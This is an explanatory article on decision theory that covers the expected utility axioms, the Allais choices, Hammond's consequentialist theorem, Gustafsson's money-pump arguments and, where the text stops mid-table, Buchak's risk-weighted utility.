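# Non-expected-utility preferences and lotteries: whether they can be combined

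## Lotteries, mixtures and the axioms of expected utility

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. Its standard account of choice under risk is expected utility theory, in which the agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and prefers the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, called axioms, chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, even if it never thinks in numbers. Much of the argument since then has been about whether a sensible agent may violate one of these axioms, and whether an agent that does so can still handle gambles.

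The theory replaced the rule, used by seventeenth-century mathematicians such as Pascal and Fermat, that a gamble is worth its average payoff. *Choice Under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1990) describes the puzzle that discredited this rule. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $1 if that takes one toss, $2 if it takes two, $4 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, yet few people would give up more than a moderate sum to play. To solve the puzzle, Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently proposed that a gain of $2,000 need not be worth twice as much as a gain of $1,000. If utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, someone who owns $50,000 should value the game at about $9.

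### Why a ranking of sure outcomes is not enough

Two people who both prefer more money to less will rank all sure sums the same way, but they may still rank gambles differently. Bonanno (2015), a game theory textbook, uses the choice between $28 for certain and a coin flip between $10 and $50, which pays $30 on average, to show that they may disagree even if both are risk averse, meaning that both would rather have a gamble's average payoff for certain than the gamble itself. Suppose one person's utility is the square root of the money. The sure $28 is then worth 5.29 to her and the flip 5.12, so she takes the sure money. Suppose the other's utility is the money raised to the power 0.9, which makes him much less risk averse. The flip is then worth 20.9 to him and the sure $28 is worth 20.1, so he takes the flip.

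One can represent a ranking of outcomes with numbers, giving better outcomes higher numbers. Economists call these numbers ordinal utilities. They record only the order, so any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows that averages of ordinal utilities therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of labels. If four prizes are labelled 0, 2, 4 and 5, a coin flip between the prizes labelled 2 and 4 averages 3, and a flip between the best and worst prizes averages 2.5. If we relabel the best prize 10, the order of the prizes stays the same, but the second flip now averages 5, more than the first.

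### Lotteries, mixtures and dominance

A lottery, or gamble, is a probability distribution over outcomes. One of Bonanno's examples pays $30 with probability 1/3, $45 with probability 5/9 and $90 with probability 1/9, for an average of $45. A sure outcome is also a lottery, in which that outcome has probability 1.

A lottery's prizes can themselves be lotteries. The mixture of lotteries X and Y, usually written pX + (1 − p)Y, gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. If X is a coin flip between $100 and nothing, Y is a sure $20, and p is 0.4, multiplying the probabilities gives a 20% chance of $100, a 20% chance of nothing and a 60% chance of $20.

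That multiplication relies on an assumption about preferences called reduction, which is that a lottery over lotteries is exactly as good as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, compares a prize of £5,000 for three heads in a row with the same prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn that also holds seven white ones. Both give a 1 in 8 chance, so under reduction they are equally good. Somebody who enjoys or hates the suspense of successive tosses would disagree. Many textbooks never list reduction among the axioms, because they define lotteries by their final probabilities, which builds the assumption into the definition. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, states it separately and notes that real people appear to violate it often.

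Some comparisons between lotteries do follow from the ranking of sure outcomes, assuming only that people prefer a higher chance of a better outcome. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some outcome a higher chance. For example, a lottery might give a 40% chance of nothing, a 40% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $100. Moving ten percentage points from nothing to $100 raises the chance of at least $50 from 60% to 70% and the chance of at least $100 from 20% to 30%. The new lottery therefore dominates the old one, and anyone who prefers more money to less should prefer it.

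Dominance leaves even some simple pairs of lotteries unranked, though, and the axioms have to fill that gap. The sure $28 gives the better chance of at least $28, and the coin flip between $10 and $50 gives the better chance of at least $50, so neither dominates. In every such case, one can make either lottery come out ahead with utilities that respect the ranking of outcomes, by putting nearly all of the rise in utility at a threshold that the favoured lottery has the better chance of reaching.

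### The four axioms

Writers differ over the exact wording, but a standard version runs as follows, for any lotteries X, Y and Z.

- Completeness: the agent prefers X to Y, or prefers Y to X, or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between Y and the mixture pX + (1 − p)Z.
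- Independence: X is at least as good as Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z is at least as good as pY + (1 − p)Z, for every p above zero.

Transitivity is the least disputed of the axioms. An agent with cyclic preferences seems willing to pay for a series of swaps that leaves it with the option it started with.

Completeness is easier to challenge than it looks. It applies to every pair of lotteries, however remote their outcomes, and doesn't allow an agent to find two lotteries incomparable. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is whether an agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Stefánsson quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Aumann worried partly because it covers hypothetical comparisons that nobody will ever face, for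 which a person may have no honest answer.

Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability can offset them. Stefánsson points out that people will cross a road to pick up a £10 note they have dropped, which is a gamble with a very small chance of death. They do this even though a common first reaction is that no chance of winning £10, however close to certainty, could justify any risk of death.

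The independence axiom needs the most explanation. (It is different from the "independence of irrelevant alternatives" in voting theory.) Machina gives the usual argument for it. An agent must choose X or Y before the toss of a coin, which may be biased. It gets its choice if the coin lands heads and Z if it lands tails. The choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then the agent is in effect choosing between X and Y, so it would seem odd to choose differently than it would have without the coin. Z should therefore not affect the choice. The argument is attractive, and it assumes that what would have happened on tails cannot affect the value of what happens on heads.

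### The theorem and the utility it yields

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, assuming reduction, an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. An example extended from the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the idea of the proof. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. By continuity, some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is as good to her as Bangkok for certain. Suppose that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. We can then set the utility of Amsterdam at 0, Cardiff at 1 and Bangkok at 3/4.

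She now faces a more complicated lottery, with a 20% chance of Cardiff, 40% of Bangkok and 40% of Amsterdam. Independence allows her to replace Bangkok with the lottery she finds equally good. Reduction then combines the two stages into one, in which the total chance of Cardiff is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.5. She therefore finds the original lottery exactly as good as a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Every lottery over the three cities can be reduced in this way to one number, the chance of the best city in an equivalent best-or-worst lottery, and that number is the lottery's expected utility. Completeness ensures that she can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity ensures that her comparisons are consistent from one step to the next. Bonanno proves the general case by the same substitutions, one outcome at a time. An interviewer can use the same method to measure someone's utilities,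 and with m outcomes needs at most m − 1 questions, one for the ranking and one for each outcome between the best and the worst.

These utilities carry more information than a ranking. The only changes allowed are multiplying them all by a positive number and adding a constant to them all, so the traveller's cities could just as well score 1, 4 and 5. With either set of scores, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero and the size of a degree but not in anything that matters. Utility of this kind is cardinal, so comparisons between differences and between averages have definite answers.

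The traveller's "three times" came from her choices among gambles, and it takes a further claim to read it as how much more she wants one trip than another. Stefánsson describes two people who both insist that the step from winning nothing to winning £50 matters to them exactly as much as the step from £50 to £100. One eagerly accepts an even bet to win or lose £100, and the other refuses it. They say that they value the money alike and simply feel differently about risk. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility cannot represent them this way, because it can only account for their different choices by giving them differently curved utilities for money. Economists have often accepted this because they regard utility as a device for describing choices, which needs no counterpart in the mind. Critics think that it conflates how much people value money with how they feel about risk.

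### Why independence means parallel lines

A diagram of lotteries over three outcomes makes independence easier to understand. The worst outcome has utility u₁, the middle one u₂ and the best u₃. If p₁ is the probability of the worst outcome and p₃ the probability of the best, the middle outcome has probability 1 − p₁ − p₃. Each lottery is then a point in a triangle, with p₁ on the horizontal axis and p₃ on the vertical axis. The corner where both are zero is the middle outcome for certain. Moving up or to the left always leads to a lottery that dominates the original one.

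Expected utility at a point is u₁p₁ + u₂(1 − p₁ − p₃) + u₃p₃. Hold this at a fixed level, solve for p₃, and the result is a straight line with slope

(u₂ − u₁) / (u₃ − u₂).

The slope does not depend on the level, so the lines that join equally good lotteries are all parallel. For the traveller, the slope is 0.75/0.25, or 3. Anywhere in the triangle, she will accept a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of Amsterdam in return for a three-point increase in the chance of Cardiff. More risk-averse agents have steeper lines, and Machina observes that the slope of one line is enough to determine an agent's preferences over the whole triangle.

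The same shape follows from independence without any mention of utility. Suppose the agent is indifferent between X and Y. Mix each with Y in the same proportion to get pX + (1 − p)Y and Y itself. By independence the agent is indifferent between these two, so every point on the segment from X to Y is as good as its ends, and the indifference line is straight. Now mix X and Y with a third lottery Z, again in the same proportion. The two mixtures are the ends of a shorter segment, shifted towards Z and parallel to the original, and by independence the agent is indifferent between them too. Preference is therefore linear in the probabilities, meaning that the agent trades off chances at the same rate however good or bad the lottery already is.

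### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais thought that many reasonable people do not trade off chances at a constant rate. At a meeting in 1952 he put a pair of choices to an audience of experts on risk, and he published the problem the following year. Two of the gambles are:

- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

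And the other two:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Most people who answer choose A over B and D over C. Each choice seems easy to defend. A 1% risk of getting nothing is hard to accept when the alternative is a guaranteed million. But when people are very likely to win nothing either way, a drop in the chance of winning from 11% to 10% seems small compared with a prize five times as large.

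Yet no utility function fits the pair. Writing u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of the three prizes:

A over B: u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

D over C: 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two conclusions contradict each other. Risk aversion in the ordinary sense is no help, because the proof places no limit on how sharply the value of money falls off. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, run the same argument on prizes half as large, and they also lay the gambles out as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. With the prizes above, in millions of dollars, the layout is this:

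| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

On tickets 12 to 100, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. Without that column, A is identical to C, and B to D. As mixtures, both choices are between a sure $1 million and a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million, each with a weight of 11%. The remaining 89% goes to a sure $1 million in A and B and to nothing in C and D. Independence implies that the outcome with the 89% weight should not affect the choice, but for most people it does.

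In the triangle, the four gambles are the corners of a parallelogram. Moving from A to B or from C to D adds one percentage point to the chance of winning nothing and ten points to the chance of winning $5 million, so both steps have a slope of 10. An expected utility maximiser whose indifference lines are steeper than that picks A and C, and one whose lines are flatter picks B and D. An agent that picks A and D must have lines that are steeper than that near the sure million and flatter near the corner where winning nothing is almost certain. Machina calls this pattern "fanning out". The better the agent's prospects in one part of the gamble, the less risk it will take in the rest.

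A second pattern, which also goes back to Allais, involves only two prizes. Someone who prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 must, by independence, prefer a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 20% chance of $4,000, since the second pair of options is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. In experiments on such choices, people again show a systematic tendency to switch to the $4,000 option.

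Leonard Savage, the statistician who extended expected utility theory to subjective probabilities, gave the common answers when he first met the Allais problem. He then thought about the tickets, decided that his preference for D over C was an error, and reversed it. Pawitan and Lee reasonably ask why he reversed that preference rather than the one for A over B, since the axiom requires only that the two choices match. Savage's reversal has not proved typical. Machina reports that when later experimenters gave people written arguments for and against the expected utility answers, they found no predominant swing towards those answers. This makes it hard to explain all the common answers as mistakes that a moment's reflection would correct, though it does not show that they are rational.

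### What each departure gives up

Together the axioms amount to maximising expected utility, so rejecting the theory means rejecting at least one of them or the reduction assumption. One reply to Allais keeps them all by counting the disappointment of getting nothing after turning down a sure million as part of the outcome. "Nothing" in B and "nothing" in D are then different outcomes, so the contradiction disappears, but it becomes difficult to decide which descriptions of outcomes are legitimate. Each of the other departures drops an assumption and makes something about gambles harder.

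| Kind of preference | What it drops | What becomes hard about gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a gamble as a whole, as in risk-weighted utility, where the weight on each gain in utility is a function of the chance of getting at least that much | Independence | A preference between two lotteries may reverse inside a mixture, so a plan that looked best at the start may look worse once some of the uncertainty has gone |
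| Preferential gaps, where the agent prefers neither of two options and a small improvement to one does not change that | Completeness | No single utility scale covers all the outcomes, and the agent needs some other rule for lotteries over outcomes it cannot compare |
| Lexical priority, where any gain in one good outranks every gain in another | Continuity | A minute chance of the higher good can outweigh any certain amount of the lower one |
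| A liking or dislike for gambling in stages | Reduction | The final probabilities no longer settle a lottery's value, so the agent cannot simplify a chain of gambles by multiplying through |

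## The view that acting under risk requires expected utility

In the usual argument for the independence axiom, an agent chooses before a coin lands. People who make the common Allais choices can reply that what happens on tails does matter to them. In stronger arguments, the agent chooses after the coin lands. In some of these situations, an agent that violates the axioms will abandon a plan it preferred or pay for something it could have kept for free.

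### Decision trees

A decision tree is a diagram of a problem that unfolds in stages. At a choice point the agent picks a branch, and at a chance point a random event with known probabilities determines the branch. Every path ends in an outcome. A plan lists what the agent will do at each choice point it might reach. Each plan amounts to a lottery, and multiplying the probabilities along the branches gives the lottery's probabilities. An agent that accepts reduction can therefore rank its plans by ranking these lotteries.

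### The Allais choices in two stages

Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, traces the application of such trees to the Allais choices to a 1968 book by the decision analyst Howard Raiffa. It takes two trees. Both start with a chance point, and with probability 11% the agent reaches a choice between a sure $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. With probability 89% the agent makes no choice. It then gets $1 million in the first tree and nothing in the second. Multiplying the probabilities turns the four plans into the four Allais gambles:

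| | Plan to take the sure million | Plan to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First tree (89% branch pays $1 million) | A: $1 million for certain | B: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million, 1% of nothing |
| Second tree (89% branch pays nothing) | C: 11% chance of $1 million | D: 10% chance of $5 million |

An agent with the common preferences ranks A above B, so in the first tree it plans to take the sure million. It ranks D above C, so in the second tree it plans to gamble. When it reaches the choice point, the 89% branch has been ruled out, and the remaining options are the same in both trees. If its choice depends only on those options, it must choose the same way in both. If it takes the million, it abandons its plan in the second tree and ends up with C. If it gambles, it abandons its plan in the first tree and ends up with B.

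The argument doesn't involve utilities, and it holds whichever option the agent favours at the choice point. An agent that is exactly indifferent there could follow whichever plan it had made, but adding a dollar to the gamble's prizes would make it prefer the gamble. It would then again abandon its plan in the first tree, as long as its preference for A over B is worth more than that dollar.

The agent knew from the start that it had an 11% chance of reaching this point and what it would find there, so it cannot defend changing its plan, as people often can, by saying that it learned something unexpected. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, connects this kind of foreseeable mistake with an example that Savage gave when he explained why he changed his mind about Allais. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio,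 for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. If he already had the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio. Savage thought that the man had made an error, and the example helps explain why Savage came to distrust his own preference for D over C. One more percentage point looks trifling next to a large chance of winning nothing, just as the price of the radio does next to the price of the car.

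An agent with Allais preferences could respond by predicting its later choice and planning around it (sophisticated choice), or by keeping to its original plan regardless (resolute choice). The arguments below all rule out resolute choice, and the money pumps are designed to exploit agents that use sophisticated choice.

### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond extended the argument from the Allais choices to every finite tree. He started from behaviour and did not assume that the agent has a preference ranking at all. What he assumed was a rule that marks at least one option as acceptable, and possibly several, at each choice point of each tree. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the theorem with three premises:

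- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite tree that one can build from a given set of outcomes.
- Consistency across subtrees: the rule marks the same options at a choice point whether that point belongs to a larger tree or begins a tree of its own.
- Consequentialism, which is Hammond's name for forward-looking choice: if two trees make the same lotteries available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both, whatever the shape of the trees.

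Hammond's consistency premise concerns only what the agent actually does, so the agent may revise its plans at every step. An Allais agent that takes the sure million at the choice point in both trees therefore satisfies the premise. It violates consequentialism, because it ends up with C in the second tree but picks D in a single-stage choice between C and D. The two decision problems offer the same lotteries and differ only in the shape of the tree.

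The proof of independence needs one more tree of this kind. With probability p the agent reaches a choice between X and Y, and otherwise it gets Z. Its plans amount to two lotteries, the mixture of X with Z and the mixture of Y with Z. By consistency, X is acceptable at the choice point exactly when it is acceptable in a plain choice between X and Y. By consequentialism, the mixture containing X is then acceptable in any tree that offers just these two mixtures, including one where the agent picks between them directly. So X is at least as good as Y if and only if the mixture of X with Z is at least as good as the mixture of Y with Z, which is the full independence axiom.

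Transitivity comes from trees without chance points. Suppose X is acceptable when the only alternative is Y, and Y is acceptable when the only alternative is Z. When all three are available, the rule must mark at least one as acceptable. If it marks Z, we can draw the tree so that the agent reaches Z through a later choice between Y and Z. Y is acceptable at that point, so Y is acceptable from the whole set too. By the same reasoning, if Y is acceptable from the whole set, so is X. X is therefore acceptable from the whole set whichever option the rule marks. We can also draw the tree so that the agent reaches X through a later choice between X and Z. X must be acceptable in that choice because it is acceptable from the whole set, so X is at least as good as Z.

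Completeness is easier to derive, since it follows from the assumption that the rule always marks something. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) is a post that summarises the 1988 theorems in plain language. Anthony DiGiovanni objected in the comments that the theorems show only that an agent's behaviour can be represented as complete. An agent that found two lotteries incomparable and picked arbitrarily would look just like one that found them equally good.

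That is correct for any single pair of options, but with three options it matters that a preferential gap survives a small improvement to one of them. Suppose an agent would accept either an apple or an orange, and either the orange or a slightly worse apple. By the transitivity just proved, it must then find the worse apple acceptable even when the better one is available. The theorem therefore excludes an agent that treats both options as acceptable wherever it has a gap. It doesn't show that an agent must consult a complete ranking to choose.

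The three premises don't yield expected utility by themselves. Hammond gives the example of an agent that always prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the best outcome, and looks at the chance of the middle outcome only to break ties. Its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, but no utility function represents them. Suppose one lottery gives equal chances of the best and worst outcomes, and a second gives equal chances of the best and middle outcomes. The agent takes the second. But if we shift any probability, however small, from worst to best in the first lottery, it takes the first.

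To exclude such agents, Hammond adds a continuity premise: if an option stays acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach some limit, it must also be acceptable at the limit. An agent who satisfies all four premises maximises expected utility. Hammond also restricts the theory to branches with positive probability, since it would otherwise trivially imply that no outcome is ever worth avoiding.

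How much the theorem proves depends on what counts as an outcome. Hammond considers the consistency premise "almost tautological", because an agent that reaches a choice point faces only the rest of the tree. If an earlier resolution still matters, he would include it in the outcome, along with whether the agent honoured it. He defends consequentialism in the same way, but concedes that the premise has content only once the set of outcomes is specified. The Allais choices violate his premises if sums of money describe the outcomes completely, but may not if the description should also include disappointment.

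### Money pumps for independence

Money pumps are meant to show what harm is done when Allais preferences lead an agent to abandon its plans. In a money pump, an agent that knows every offer in advance ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses money pumps to defend completeness, transitivity and independence, and uses a similar but weaker argument for continuity.

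The best-known money pump fails if the agent must know the offers in advance. In Gustafsson's opening story, a candidate is offered a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to that, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges him $20 for each swap until he has the original offer again and is $60 poorer. A candidate with foresight would anticipate the last swap and stop at the assistant professorship.

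Gustafsson therefore puts the payment first. The dean asks for a small fee to leave the candidate with his full professorship and make no more offers. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take the assistant post over the full professorship. At the second offer, he would therefore take the associate post over the assistant one. Refusing to pay thus leads to the associate post, which he likes less than the full professorship minus the fee, so he pays. He could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers.

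The money-pump argument for independence has the same structure and applies to the second Allais pattern. Suppose an agent prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.

1. The agent holds a ticket with a 20% chance of $4,000, which pays out in two stages. It has a 25% chance of surviving the first stage and then an 80% chance of winning.
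2. If the ticket survives the first stage, an exploiter will offer to exchange it for a sure $3,000. The agent knows that it would accept.
3. Keeping the ticket and waiting is therefore worth no more to it than a 25% chance of $3,000.
4. Before the first stage, the exploiter offers to cancel the later exchange for $10. The agent would rather have a 20% chance of $4,000, even after paying $10, than a 25% chance of $3,000. It pays.

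The agent now has its original ticket and $10 less, whatever happens. It could have kept both the ticket and the $10 by refusing both offers. In effect, it has paid $10 to stop itself from accepting $3,000 later.

The central premise of *Money-Pump Arguments* is decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at a choice point depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. This is forward-looking choice again, and it is why the agent in the example can't just keep its ticket. Gustafsson also assumes that the agent predicts its later choices by reasoning backwards, that it would pay some small amount for anything it strictly prefers, and that a rational agent never pays for what it could knowingly have kept for free. The second of these assumptions is different from the continuity axiom. Another premise is that rational preferences never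 force an agent to break a requirement of rationality.

Backward reasoning has a well-known weakness, which is that an agent may have no good reason to trust itself to be rational at a later offer it could reach only by making a mistake. Gustafsson builds the money pumps for independence so that the agent's first purchase ends the series. He then needs to assume only that the agent stays rational, and expects to stay rational, at points it can reach without choosing irrationally.

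### A pump for the Allais choices themselves

The ticket pump doesn't quite work against someone who picks A and D in the original Allais problem, because those choices don't determine how she ranks a sure million against a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Gustafsson addresses her case by adapting another argument, one from Raiffa's 1968 book.

The agent holds a ticket that gives it gamble C if a fair coin lands heads and gamble B if it lands tails. After the toss, the exploiter will offer, for $2, to exchange C for D if the coin landed heads, or B for A if it landed tails. The agent would pay more than $2 for either swap, so it knows it will accept whichever one it is offered. Before the toss, the exploiter offers to cancel the swaps for $1.

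Without any swaps, the ticket gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. With the swaps, it gives D on heads and A on tails, and the overall chances are the same. The agent can therefore see that the swaps would cost it $2 without changing its chances. It pays $1 to avoid them, although it could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

This pump needs one more premise, which is hard to object to: a lottery becomes worse if every outcome becomes worse and the probabilities stay the same. Gustafsson notes that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends the common Allais choices, accepts an even stronger dominance principle. The pump again relies on reduction, because the agent has to judge the ticket by its final probabilities. Raiffa used similar reasoning in 1961, but the agents in his examples did not end up with a surely worse version of what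 they could have kept.

Gustafsson (2020) makes much the same case without an exploiter in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*. The argument relies on the principle that, at any point it can reach, an agent never follows a plan if it prefers the lottery from another plan available there. Consider again the ticket with the 20% chance of $4,000, with a free exchange for $3,000 after the first stage. If the agent would accept the exchange, it is following a plan at the start when it prefers the other one. If it would refuse, it will be doing the same after the first stage. It breaks the principle either way. The argument needs only one other premise, that rational preferences never force an agent to break the principle. But the principle applies at every point in the tree, so anyone who thinks that an earlier plan can justify a later choice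 will reject it.

### Which versions of independence the arguments support

The independence axiom has stronger and weaker versions, and the arguments that assume the least support only the weaker ones. In the table, "mixture" means a mixture with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

| Version | What it requires | What the pump needs beyond the premises already listed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | If the agent prefers X to Y, it does not prefer Y's mixture to X's | Nothing |
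| Constant outcomes | If the agent prefers X's mixture to Y's, replacing the shared third lottery with another never reverses the preference | Making every outcome worse makes a lottery worse |
| Strong | If the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers X's mixture to Y's | Completeness, transitivity and a stronger dominance principle |
| Full | X is at least as good as Y if and only if X's mixture is at least as good as Y's | The same as for the strong version, and that a version of an option that is certainly inferior in something the agent cares about is worse |

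The common Allais choices violate the constant-outcomes version, so the argument against them does not depend on completeness. But the derivation of expected utility needs at least the strong version. Gustafsson shows this with an invented theory that he considers implausible. Outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling, and a lottery's value is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that difference is negative. A sure good outcome is worth 1 and a sure neutral outcome is worth 0, but if each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures are worth 0. The theory satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and both weaker versions of independence, but it isn't expected utility theory.

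A short argument leads from the weak version to the strong one. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but finds their mixtures equally good, and suppose X is then made slightly worse, by so little that the agent still prefers it to Y. By dominance, the mixture with the worsened X is worse than the mixture with the original X. By transitivity, it is also worse than the mixture with Y. The agent therefore prefers the worsened X to Y but prefers the mixture with Y to the mixture with the worsened X, so the ticket pump applies.

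### Completeness

The strong version of independence and Gustafsson's argument for transitivity both rely on completeness, so much depends on whether there is a money pump for completeness. In 2020 he wrote that sequential dominance arguments seemed unable to establish it. His 2022 book contains an attempted money pump for completeness that forces the agent to pay.

An agent might have a preferential gap between an apple and an orange that remains if either fruit comes with a small cost. The obvious way to exploit it is to offer it the orange for its apple, and then the apple back for the orange and a cent. Neither trade is irrational, so the agent might accept both and end up a cent poorer. It might also keep the orange, in which case the exploiter has only swapped fruit. A cautious agent would refuse the first trade, since it could lead to a worse version of the apple and can't lead to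 anything the agent prefers to the apple.

Gustafsson gives a case in which this caution works against the agent. The agent starts with the apple and knows that it will get up to four offers: the apple minus one cent, the apple minus two cents, the orange, and the orange minus one cent. The offers stop as soon as it accepts one. If it refuses them all, it keeps the apple for free.

At the fourth offer it might accept or refuse, since it has a gap between the apple and the slightly costlier orange. At the third it accepts the orange, because refusing could leave it with the orange minus a cent and could not lead to anything it prefers to the orange. At the second it might choose either the apple minus two cents or the orange it expects to accept next. So at the first offer it pays the cent, because refusing might leave it with the apple minus two cents and could not lead to anything it prefers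 to the apple minus one cent.

The caution premise is easier to dispute than anything in the money pumps for independence. An agent that is certain it will break ties in favour of the orange seems to need no caution. Gustafsson replies that, given separability, this tie-breaking rule could not make the other choice irrational when the time came. The money pump for completeness therefore relies on separability too, and on the claim that an agent should guard against every later choice that would not be irrational, even one it is sure it won't make.

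### Continuity

Neither approach derives continuity from its other premises. Hammond had to add it as a premise about behaviour, and Gustafsson admits that he has only something close to a money pump for it.

His example is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death for the second bar. If she holds a lottery that almost certainly gives her two bars but otherwise kills her, she will pay some fixed amount to remove the risk, however small the risk is. In the opposite case, an agent would take any chance of some supreme good over a lesser good for certain. An exploiter can charge this agent a fixed fee for an arbitrarily small chance of the supreme good.

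In both cases the exploiter collects a fixed sum and gives up almost nothing, though the agent does get a slightly better chance of what it cares about most. Gustafsson therefore needs a new principle, that a rational agent will not pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in its chances. He concedes that this may not be as plausible as the rule against paying for what one could have kept for free, but he still finds it compelling. He also notes that a rule that gives absolute priority to avoiding the worst outcomes can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and that no exploiter can lead an agent that follows it into a sure loss.

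The obvious objection is that an agent might value the supreme good infinitely more than the alternative. Gustafsson answers that such an agent should pay any finite sum for any increase in the chance of getting that good, which he thinks is fanatical. But he grants that an infinite difference in preference might justify this behaviour, so his argument is compelling only for agents that have no such differences, or none that are rationally permissible.

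## The view that a gamble should be judged as a whole

Hammond's theorem and the money pumps provide arguments against preferences that violate independence. Some theorists resist these arguments rather than give up the common Allais preferences. They keep completeness and transitivity, so their agents can rank any two gambles, but they hold that how much an outcome adds to a gamble's value may depend on the gamble's other possible outcomes. Lara Buchak has developed the most discussed version of this view as a theory of how people ought to choose.

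### Two reasons to refuse a bet

Alice and Bob both prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip between nothing and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk getting nothing. Buchak (2014), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, calls Alice's reason local, because it concerns particular outcomes, and Bob's reason global, because it concerns features of the whole gamble, such as its minimum or its spread. Expected utility theory can explain both choices only by assuming that the second $50 adds less utility than the first, which is true only of Alice.

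An economist who regards utility as only a way to describe choices may not care what Bob thinks about money. Buchak answers that a wrong account of his reasons leads to wrong predictions about his other choices, and she cites a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. If an expected utility maximiser would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at any level of wealth, she must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large. This is because each refusal of the small bet implies that an extra dollar loses value over a range of $210, and these losses compound as wealth rises until further money is worth almost nothing to her.

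The assumption about every level of wealth is strong, but a weaker one has similarly implausible consequences. If she refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $105 whenever she has less than $350,000, then with $340,000 she must also refuse a coin flip between losing $4,000 and gaining $635,670, which few people who turn down small bets would do.

In Buchak's positive argument, an agent pursuing its ends when nothing is guaranteed has to judge how much it values each outcome and how likely each action is to produce it. Buchak thinks the agent must also decide how much of a guaranteed decent result to give up for a chance of a better one, because the first two judgements don't settle what to do. Two people can value money identically, agree about all the odds and still differ on this, as Bob differs from someone who would take the flip. Under expected utility theory, everyone must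 go by the average. Buchak sees no more reason for rationality to dictate this than to dictate how much everyone should value money. Someone who plays safe in her sense need not expect bad luck or dislike the feeling of taking a risk.

This shows that the agent has a question to answer, but some answers could still be irrational. If Hammond's and Gustafsson's arguments work, only one answer is rational.

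### Risk-weighted utility

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) explains her formula using the example of a man who must choose between a dull but stable job, with a utility of 4, and a risky start-up.

| How the start-up does | Probability | Utility | Gain over the next-worse result | Chance of doing at least this well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It fails | 20% | 1 | 1 (from zero) | 100% |
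| Moderate success | 50% | 4 | 3 | 80% |
| Great success | 29% | 6 | 2 | 30% |
| Amazing success | 1% | 7 | 1 | 1% |

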